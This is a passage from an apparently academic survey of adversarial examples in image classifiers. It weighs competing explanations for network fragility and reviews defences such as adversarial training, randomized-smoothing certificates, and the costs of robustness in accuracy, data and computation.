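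Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the ordinary score can also grow with the number of pixels. Whether a worst-case change of 0.96 matters depends on the size of that score. Suppose the colour values are centred on zero and have a typical size of 0.25. If their signs are unrelated to those of the weights, the score is typically about 0.14, and the worst-case change is seven times as large. If every value has the same sign as its weight, the score is about 7.7, and the worst-case change is only an eighth of it. In the second case, adding pixels increases the score and the worst-case change in the same proportion, so larger images are no easier to attack.

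To test this, Tanay and Griffin enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. Linear classifiers had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes, and the changes needed to fool them looked equally strong to a person. They also designed two classes of images that have no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half, so an attacker could change its answer only by turning the right half from black to white, which changes the true class. Linearity in many dimensions is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

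Networks may also be less linear than the linearity explanation assumes. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a huge number of regions and is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the line from an image to its adversarial example crosses many regions, more than a line in a random direction does. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, in which the image and its adversarial example lie in the same linear region. But a score can still rise fairly steadily across many regions, which is enough for the single-step attack to work.

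### A boundary close to the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed another explanation. Natural images vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can separate the classes correctly while its boundary runs very close to the images in a direction where they hardly vary.

For example, describe each image by two numbers. The first, $a$, is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while $z$ varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier with the score $a+kz$ has its boundary at a distance of

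$$\frac{|a+kz|}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

from the image. With $k=0$ this distance is 1. With $k=100$, the second number typically changes the score by only 0.1, so the classifier still gets practically every image right, but the distance has shrunk to about 0.01. An attacker can cross the boundary by moving the image slightly along $z$. A random change in a space with thousands of dimensions would rarely go far in that direction, which explains why noise does little harm.

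Tanay and Griffin measure a boundary's tilt as its angle from the boundary of a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average. In one of their examples, the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other. In that example, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the images.

Training could tilt a boundary for two reasons. The direction of low variance may contain real information about the class, in which case the tilt improves accuracy. Or the classifier may have overfitted, learning chance patterns in its training set. Tanay and Griffin found that support vector machines had much stronger adversarial examples when the penalty on large weights was too weak. But Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training, did not significantly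 reduce the vulnerability of deep networks, as it should have if overfitting were the main cause.

Tilting also can't explain every case, because some adversarial examples lie among the data rather than beside them. Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the inner sphere itself, where all the points of that class lay. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) found that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks stay closer to natural images, and conjectured that the training removes the tilt. That finding would also fit a network that has stopped using faint but useful patterns.

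### Features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that adversarial examples persist mainly because networks learn faint patterns that help them classify images. Suppose pictures of cats contain a texture that raises certain pixels by 2 brightness levels, and pictures of dogs contain the reverse. A network that detects the texture can classify the pictures accurately. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can reverse the texture without anyone noticing.

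In their definitions, a feature $f$ is a function that gives each image a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the label $y$ is 1 or −1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

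A useful, non-robust feature helps a network predict the correct label, but a small, deliberate change to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network learns both robust and non-robust features. Two networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same features, which would explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

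To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and used it to alter the training images. They changed each picture slightly until the network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. Every label therefore looked wrong to a person. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

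In one version, all the images in a class were given the same wrong label. A network that relied on the visible content would learn these wrong labels and misclassify almost every test image. Instead, the new network classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned to do this mostly from the small changes, so the patterns that fooled the first network also helped the second recognise real images.

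Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that contained mainly the features a robust network uses. For each original training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until a robust network represented both in the same way. A network trained on the adjusted images by ordinary methods had some robustness. When they used an ordinary network instead of a robust one to make the images, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

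Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggests that the changes to the mislabelled images might contain faint traces of visible features, such as a cat's outline, which would partly explain the results. When the false labels were random, he attributed at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy to robust features. This explanation is weaker when each class always gets the same false label, because faint traces of the cat would have to outweigh a clearly visible dog.

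Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He trained ten other networks and looked for changes to images that made the target network choose a wrong class while the ten still chose the correct one. He then repeated the mislabelling experiment with ordinary adversarial examples and with his own. The figures are percentages. The third column shows the new network's accuracy on clean images, and the last shows how often it gave them the false label that images with the same visible content had in training.

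| Changes to the training images | Also fool another network | Correct label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, $\ell_\infty$ | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary attack, $\ell_2$ | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_2$ | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

His changes almost always fooled the target network but rarely fooled another network, and new networks learned nothing useful from them. Even with the ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attack, the new network relied on the visible content more often than on the hidden patterns. The strength of the original result therefore depends on the attack used.

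Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, removing the other kind will not make networks robust. They also pointed out that new networks learned nothing from the changes that don't transfer, as their explanation would predict.

Nakkiran also objected that Ilyas and colleagues define useful, non-robust features too broadly. Any robust feature becomes non-robust but stays useful if one adds a term that is zero on all natural images but large right beside them, and this weakness has nothing to do with the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such cases, but argue that their experiment rules them out, because a network trained on such an artificial feature would not recognise clean images.

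Later work found limits to how useful non-robust features are. In 2023, Li and colleagues tested them with methods that learn from images without labels, such as predicting the hidden parts of a picture, and found them much less useful than ordinary or robust features. They therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts for particular kinds of training. They also found that ordinary training on the robust features left networks largely vulnerable to AutoAttack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduces the mislabelling result, but argues that researchers should distinguish adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which do not.

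The experiment was also a precursor to the clean-label poison that Fowl and colleagues later made from adversarial examples. Nakkiran noted that if Ilyas and colleagues had kept the true labels, the trained network would, by symmetry, have put clean images in a particular wrong class 43.7% of the time.

### The bias of gradient training

Many settings of the weights fit the same training data, and some are far more robust than others. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that gradient training of two-layer ReLU networks can end at a fragile setting even when a robust one exists. The proof relies on earlier theorems about training that continues after a network has fitted all its data. In the long run, the weights approach a solution to the maximum-margin problem, the problem of finding the smallest weights that classify every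 training example with a given margin.

A simplified case shows why small weights can be fragile. Suppose a class has $m$ training examples, each with a norm of $\sqrt d$ and all perpendicular to one another. A unit with input weights $u$ and output weight $v$ computes $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x)$, and the network has to output 1 for each example. It can use a separate unit for every example, or a single unit that points along the sum of them all. The smallest possible totals of the squared weights are

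$$\underbrace{\frac{2m}{\sqrt d}}_{\text{separate units}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{2\sqrt{\frac md}}_{\text{one shared unit}}$$

For 100 examples, the shared unit needs a tenth as much weight as separate units. But each example extends only $\sqrt{d/m}$ in the shared direction, which is a tenth of its norm when there are 100 examples. An attacker can switch the unit off by moving an example that far in the opposite direction. A robust network can use separate units, with thresholds high enough that each unit responds only to inputs near its own example. This network withstands changes proportional to $\sqrt d$ regardless of the number of examples, but the thresholds require even larger weights.

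Vardi and colleagues proved that every network that satisfies the first-order conditions of the maximum-margin problem has this weakness. A single change with a norm of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ fools it on all the examples of a class. The proof requires nearly perpendicular examples, so there can't be many more of them than dimensions. This excludes datasets such as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions. In 2023, Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro allowed more examples by assuming they form $k$ clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. The trained network then classifies new examples well, but a change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ still fools it.

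These distances are much too large to explain what happens with photographs. Leaving aside constant factors, ten clusters would give a change of about 32% of an image's norm. In the ordinary network that Fawzi and colleagues tested, a change of 0.02% was enough to fool the network on a quarter of the images. Matching that figure would take 25 million clusters, and 3,072 dimensions don't have room for that many nearly perpendicular centres. The theorems only set upper limits, so they are compatible with more fragile networks, but something else must account for most of the fragility.

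The result also depends on the type of network. In 2024, Min and Vidal proved that gradient training on the same kind of clustered data finds a robust network when the ReLU is modified to raise its output to a power. Gradient training therefore does not inherently produce fragile networks, at least on such simple data.

In an experiment by Nakkiran, further training made a network less robust. He made images that were all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the training data. After twenty passes it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer for almost every test image. To fit a white image labelled "black", the network has to change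 its answer sharply over a short distance, and these sharp changes also affect correctly labelled images nearby. The effect required both the pixel noise and the wrong labels, so the experiment shows overfitting rather than the bias that the theorems describe.

### More features than dimensions

Another possible explanation is that networks represent more features than their layers have units. Researchers who study the internal workings of networks often describe a layer's activations as a weighted sum, $h=\sum_i a_i f_i$, where $f_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ and $a_i$ is the feature's strength. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from any given input, the layer can represent many more than 20 by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition.

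Overlapping features interfere with each other, so activating feature $i$ by $a_i$ also appears to activate feature $j$ by $a_i\,(f_i\cdot f_j)$. On ordinary inputs, few features are active and the interference is small enough for the network to suppress with a threshold. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the signs so that the interference adds up, much as small pixel changes add up in a linear classifier.

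Suppose a layer represents 100 features with vectors of length 1, spread as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions. The largest effect that a change of size 1 in the features can have on the reading of one feature is

$$\sqrt{\frac{100}{20}}=\sqrt5\approx2.2$$

compared with 1 if the directions were perpendicular. A factor of 2.2 is small, but the effect could grow from one layer to the next.

Elhage and colleagues suggested a connection between superposition and adversarial examples in 2022. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested it with a toy model that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. They trained 30 versions, varying the probability that each feature is present from 100% down to 10%, because the model uses more superposition when features are rare. They then searched for input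 changes of up to 10% of the average input's norm that increased the reconstruction error.

Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped at the point where the model arranges features in pairs that point in opposite directions. In a second experiment, adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. The average interference between features was about twice as high in a non-robust model as in a robust one.

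Making features rarer also changes the inputs, which could affect robustness separately. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make the models more robust and so hide part of the effect. But some adversarially trained models were more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features or some other effect of the training must matter too.

The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct because nobody knows the true features of a ResNet-18. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, small networks that try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features chosen from a long list. They compared ImageNet networks that had received four different levels of adversarial training. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition.

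This result may have a cause other than reduced superposition, although Gorton and Lewis could think of none. Adversarial training may also make a network discard information, which would leave simpler activations that are easier to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis also had no way to change superposition in the ResNet-18 and measure the effect on robustness, so their evidence shows at most that adversarial training reduces superposition in a real network, not that reducing superposition would make the network robust.

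In a further test, they counted the active features in the last stage of the network. An ordinary image activated about 126, a single-step adversarial example 128, and one made with repeated steps 351. The large increase is consistent with an attack that works through interference. However, the single-step attack caused hardly any increase at this stage, and an autoencoder might need more features to describe unusual activations of any kind. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

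### Classes that fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues look at the whole set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. They call this the class's perceptual manifold, and use a threshold of 90%:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

To sample from it, they start with random noise and change it by gradient steps until the network is confident that it shows, say, a cat. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. One measure is the participation ratio, which they compute from the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

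$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

This measure is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction and $D$ if they vary equally in all of them. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but about 10 for natural images of one class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images.

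Salvatore and colleagues propose that such a large set comes close to every image, so a small change is enough to enter it. They model the set as an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions and a random centre. If $R$ is the root mean square of its half-axes, the average squared distance from a random point is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\;\sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R\Big\}^2$$

The 6 comes from the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. In their simulations with $D=3{,}072$, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those with all 3,072.

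This fall depends on the ellipsoid's width as well as its dimension. If $R$ is close to zero, the two terms add up to $D/6=512$ for any $d$. For example, a tiny ball can have all 3,072 dimensions and still be far from nearly every image. Even a squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, which is four times the largest $\ell_2$ change that a budget of 8/255 allows. The formula therefore shows how dimension could matter, but it doesn't explain why such small changes are enough.

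Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds that had fewer dimensions and were farther from random noise. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250, still about 25 times that of natural images. A few of their classes had ratios between 80 and 140, and some samples from these classes looked like horses, dogs or deer, whereas samples from ordinary networks looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues found the same trend on ImageNet. CLIP, which matches images with captions, had perceptual manifolds as large for a string of meaningless letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

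The method may find a high dimension because a network is fragile, so these correlations don't show that high dimension causes adversarial examples. Each sample starts as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. A tiny change is enough to fool a fragile network, so the sample keeps almost all the variety of the noise. Fooling a robust network takes a much larger change, which can make samples of the same class more alike. Adversarial training could also reduce both dimension and fragility without one causing the other.

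The relationship isn't strict either. One network had a robust accuracy of 43% even though the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. Evidently, a network can become considerably more robust while some classes still vary in nearly every direction.

In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) change a network's geometry directly by training one layer at a time and adjusting how far apart images of different classes lie compared with images of the same class. This makes the layers represent each class more compactly. On handwritten digits and small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, their networks resisted a single-step attack and random noise better than a network trained in the usual way.

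This is closer to a test of cause than a correlation across existing networks is. But Ren and colleagues control distances between internal representations, not the dimension of the set of confident inputs. The single-step attack is also weak, and their units use an activation function that flattens out for large inputs, which can hide the gradient. Repeated-step and adaptive attacks would show how much of the robustness is real.

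### Comparing the explanations

All these explanations are consistent with the findings that random noise does little harm and that adversarial training helps. The table compares them on facts that better distinguish them. The last column shows whether researchers have changed the proposed cause and measured the effect on robustness.

| Explanation | Why tiny changes are enough | Why they transfer | Why networks learn from mislabelled adversarial images | Tests that change the cause |
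|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Many pixel changes add up, if the ordinary score is small | Networks learn similar weights | The changes reveal the weights | RBF networks, which were less confident when wrong |
| Boundary tilting | The boundary runs close to the data | Explained only for tilts that improve accuracy | Explained only for tilts that improve accuracy | Stronger penalties on weights, in linear classifiers |
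| Non-robust features | Useful patterns can be very faint | Networks learn the same patterns | The changes contain useful patterns | Altered training sets, with mixed results |
| Bias of gradient training | Explained only in part, since the proven distances are too large | The harmful direction depends on the data | Not shown | A different activation function, in theory |
| Superposition | Interference adds up, perhaps over many layers | Networks may arrange features similarly | Proposed but not tested | Toy models only |
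| Dimension mismatch | Classes come close to every image, but the formula gives too large a distance | Not explained | Not explained | No direct test |

The explanation based on non-robust features has the best experimental support, but the mislabelling experiment doesn't rule out the one based on linearity. The worst change to a linear classifier's input is a copy of the signs of its weights. A new classifier trained on many such changes can relearn those weights and then do well on clean images. Tanay and Griffin's two reasons for tilting also resemble the later distinction between features and bugs, because a tilt that improves accuracy uses a non-robust feature, while one caused by overfitting is a bug.

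To test the explanations separately, researchers would have to change one proposed cause while keeping the others fixed. They could make artificial images in which every pattern that predicts the label is known and robust. If ordinary networks trained on enough correctly labelled images of this kind still had adversarial examples close to nearly every input, non-robust features could not be the cause. Nakkiran's black and white images are a simple version of this test, but his result depended on wrong labels.

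Using the same images, researchers could vary either the number of patterns or the network's width while keeping the other fixed. If superposition is the cause, robustness should fall as more patterns share each dimension, even without adversarial training. Changing only the activation function, as Min and Vidal did in theory, would test whether the bias of gradient training matters beyond simple clusters.

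Testing dimension mismatch would require a training method that shrinks the set of confident inputs without using adversarial examples. Researchers would also need a way to measure the set that doesn't start from random noise, because starting from noise might make a network appear to have a high dimension just because it is fragile. If the dimension fell and strong adaptive attacks still succeeded just as often, high dimension would be a symptom of fragility rather than its cause.

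## Defences against adversarial examples and what robustness costs

Developers can defend a model against adversarial examples without knowing why they exist. The most effective defence so far is adversarial training, in which developers alter images to fool the network throughout its training and teach it the correct labels for them. It raises robust accuracy considerably, but it takes a lot of data and computation, usually makes the network less accurate on ordinary images, and gives no guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried.

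### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss on each training image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

In adversarial training, the trainer chooses the weights, and the attacker then looks for the worst change to each image given those weights. Data poisoning is also a two-level optimization problem, but the attacker moves first by altering the training data, and the trainer then fits a model to that data.

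At each step, the training program takes a batch of images and runs projected gradient descent on each one while holding the weights fixed. It then computes the loss on the altered images, with their correct labels, and adjusts the weights to lower it. For the next batch, it runs the attack again using the updated weights. If the attack always found the worst change, and the loss were smooth, this would steadily lower the worst-case loss. In practice the attack finds a harmful change but not necessarily the worst one, so a network can do well in training and still fail against a stronger attack.

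In 2017, this method produced a digit classifier with more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, and a CIFAR-10 network with 46%. They found that a network needs far more capacity to resist attacks than to classify unaltered images, and concluded that secure networks were within reach. The best CIFAR-10 network without an added component now has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported a rise in robust accuracy from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, where the budget is half as large. A stronger attack cancelled MeanSparse's gain on CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet figure may also be too high.

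Methods that avoid adversarial training do not yet match those that use it. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) describes one built on diffusion models, a type of image generator, and reports that it still falls short of the best robust networks.

### How far more computation can take it

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how the loss under attack falls as networks and training sets grow. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, using a ten-step attack that made each training step nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. With $N$ for the number of weights and $D$ for the number of training images, they fitted the formula

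$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but $E$ remains. Even with perfect synthetic images, $E$ corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors. Their own best network used somewhat more than $10^{21}$, around a billionth as many.

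This estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, fitted a straight line to earlier published results and found that robust accuracy rose by about 4.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training computation. Extending that line gives 90% robust accuracy at around $10^{25}$ operations, a hundred thousand times fewer than the estimate above. The line can't continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, and both estimates are far beyond anything researchers have measured.

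To find out why the ceiling might be 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network. On average, people labelled about 64% of them correctly. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly too, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The study classed 727 images as invalid because the attack had changed them so much that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, most participants chose the same wrong class as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

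The usual budget of 8/255 therefore seems too large for some of these tiny photographs, and a perfect score may not be desirable. But the close match between the two figures of 90% is weak evidence for an exact ceiling, because the only human participants were three members of the research team and the attack targeted the network, not them. The attack would also produce different images against a more robust network. Even on the valid images, the network fails about one time in five.

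Stalder and colleagues have since reduced the computation needed to reach a given robust accuracy. They add random noise to each image and then smooth it with a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels but preserves sharp edges. With adversarial training, this gave a robust accuracy of 74.32% against AutoAttack, using about 35% of the training computation of the network that scored 73.71%. But robust accuracy was only 73.00% against a version of AutoAttack that accounts for the random noise, and accuracy on unaltered images was 90.12%, compared with 93.68% for the earlier network. They suspect that the filter partly hides the gradient, though some of the gain survived a custom attack that got around this. The advantage also shrank as networks and training budgets grew, so the method has not clearly raised the best robust accuracy.

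### Robust networks and human judgement

A network that resists small changes to images might still classify images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet networks labelled differently. For example, one network might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On the pictures made with it, each of the four networks agreed with an individual's choice 48.6–51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants agreed with the individual's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time.

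The networks' average of about 50% follows from the design, because whichever label a person chooses, exactly one of the two networks gives the same label. One network could still have matched people's labels much more often than the others, but none did. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They matched people's labels 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs, since these pictures are deliberately unusual, but adversarial training clearly doesn't give a network human categories.

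### Certificates from random noise

All these robust accuracies are upper bounds, because a better attack could lower them. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) improved a method that proves robustness instead. It turns any classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier, which runs $f$ on many noisy copies of the input and returns the class that $f$ chooses most often. The noise added to each colour value is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$.

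Suppose $f$ assigns the noisy copies to the winning class with probability $p_A$ and to the runner-up with probability $p_B$. The smoothed classifier's answer then can't change for any perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, so

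$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28+1.28)\approx0.64$$

The guarantee works because a small change to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly compared with its width. The old and new clouds overlap so much that $f$ must treat them similarly. Cohen and colleagues worked out which $f$ would be the most fragile. With two classes, it is one whose boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change $\delta$. For that classifier, the probability of the winning class falls to

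$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, this reaches one half when $\|\delta\|_2$ is 0.64. Any other classifier with the same probabilities does at least as well, so the proof assumes nothing about the network's design. It also shows that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates them by classifying many noisy copies. The certificate then holds with a chosen level of confidence. Even if all of 100,000 copies receive the same label, the developer can show with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is above 0.99993, which limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$.

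Cohen and colleagues obtained the following results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee at a given radius.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Accuracy without an attack | $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

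A larger radius requires more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise. In 2023, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised the certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise and so can be certified to a larger radius. This matters because the formula for $R$ doesn't contain the number of dimensions, and a radius of 0.64 might seem less impressive for a large image than for a small one. If we double an image's width and height by repeating each pixel, averaging each block of four noisy pixels halves the noise. The developer can then double $\sigma$ and certify twice the radius. The argument is weaker when the extra pixels carry fine details that the classifier needs instead of repeating the same information.

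The limits are more serious for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Changing all $d$ colour values by $\varepsilon$ gives an $\ell_2$ norm of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so a certificate of 0.64 covers a change to every value of only

$$\frac{0.64}{\sqrt{3{,}072}}\approx\frac{2.9}{255}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{0.64}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx\frac{0.42}{255}$$

The left-hand figure is for a CIFAR-10 image and the right-hand one for an ImageNet image of the usual size. Covering ImageNet's standard budget of 4/255 this way would require a radius of about 6.1, twice the largest in the table. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in 2020 that a different kind of noise would not solve this, because any noise that certifies an $\ell_\infty$ budget for every possible classifier must have a size of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ in nearly every pixel. In large images, that much noise would hide the picture.

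A method that examines a particular network could avoid that limit, because its guarantee doesn't have to hold for every classifier. But Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that the exact methods of this kind worked only for networks with up to about 100,000 internal values, far too small for ImageNet.

### The cost in accuracy

Robust networks usually do worse on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* compared the models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same design. For models with an exact match, the average loss of accuracy was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets. When approximate matches are included, only two of the 184 models compared beat their ordinary counterparts, each by less than half a point. The ordinary scores came from different training recipes, so these differences are estimates, not controlled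 measurements.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. In their example, the label $y$ is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and $d$ weak features are each normally distributed around $\eta y$ with a standard deviation of 1, where $\eta=3/\sqrt d$. A single weak feature contains almost no information about the label, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt d$. The average's mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time.

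An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta$ can move the mean of the weak features from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. A classifier that relies on their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. One that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy, because $2\eta$ is too small to reverse it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean error of $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

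$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta=19\,\delta$$

For example, a classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. More training data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data distribution.

The proof assumes that the attacker can make examples of one class look like typical examples of the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues tested whether this is true of real images. In CIFAR-10, even the closest pair of images with different labels differed by about 54 brightness levels in at least one colour value. An attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8 levels can bring two such images at most 16 levels closer by altering both. In principle, a classifier could therefore give every altered image the label of its nearest original and be both accurate and robust.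 Yang and colleagues concluded that the observed loss of accuracy comes from training methods that fail to find such a classifier.

However, Yang and colleagues proved only that a suitable classifier exists, and labelling a new photograph by its nearest training image works badly in practice. The distances between collected photographs also don't rule out ambiguous images between them, and the 727 invalid images suggest that a change of 8 levels can sometimes affect what people see. Both sides may therefore be partly right. A few images may be too ambiguous to classify robustly, but most of the loss in accuracy may be avoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network supports this, since its clean accuracy of 93.68% is only about a point below that of the ordinary network on RobustBench. But it was trained on hundreds of millions of additional images, which might also have improved an ordinary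 network.

### The cost in data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that learning a robust classifier can require many more examples than learning an accurate one, even when accuracy and robustness don't conflict. They considered two classes of points in $d$ dimensions, normally distributed around $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. One labelled example can be enough to classify new points well, but for robustness under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, every learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows almost in proportion to $\sqrt d$.

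A simple learner shows where the difference comes from. Let $d=3{,}072$, let every coordinate of $\theta^*$ be 1 or −1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 4.3. The learner estimates $\theta^*$ by averaging its $n$ examples, after reversing the signs of those from the second class, and uses the result $w$ as the weights of a linear classifier. An attack with a budget of $\varepsilon$ then lowers the score for the correct class by

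$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

With one example, $w$ is mostly noise. The noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up the coordinates of a new point, so clean accuracy is about 99.8%. But the attacker can choose the sign of every change, so the noise in all the weights helps the attack. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, robust accuracy is only about 1%. Averaging 19 examples reduces the noise enough to raise robust accuracy above 99.9%.

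How many extra examples robust learning needs depends on the data distribution and the type of classifier. Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every coordinate is 1 or −1, much like the nearly black and white pixels of handwritten digits. A classifier can remove a small perturbation from such data by rounding each coordinate, and then robust learning takes no more examples than ordinary learning. Photographs have many intermediate shades, so rounding does not help in the same way.

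Extra data helps on photographs, and people don't have to label it. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 additional images, and adversarial training on them substantially improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Later networks used synthetic images for the same purpose. According to the scaling formula, each additional image helps less as the set grows, and poor synthetic images raise the loss that remains.

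### The cost in computation and size

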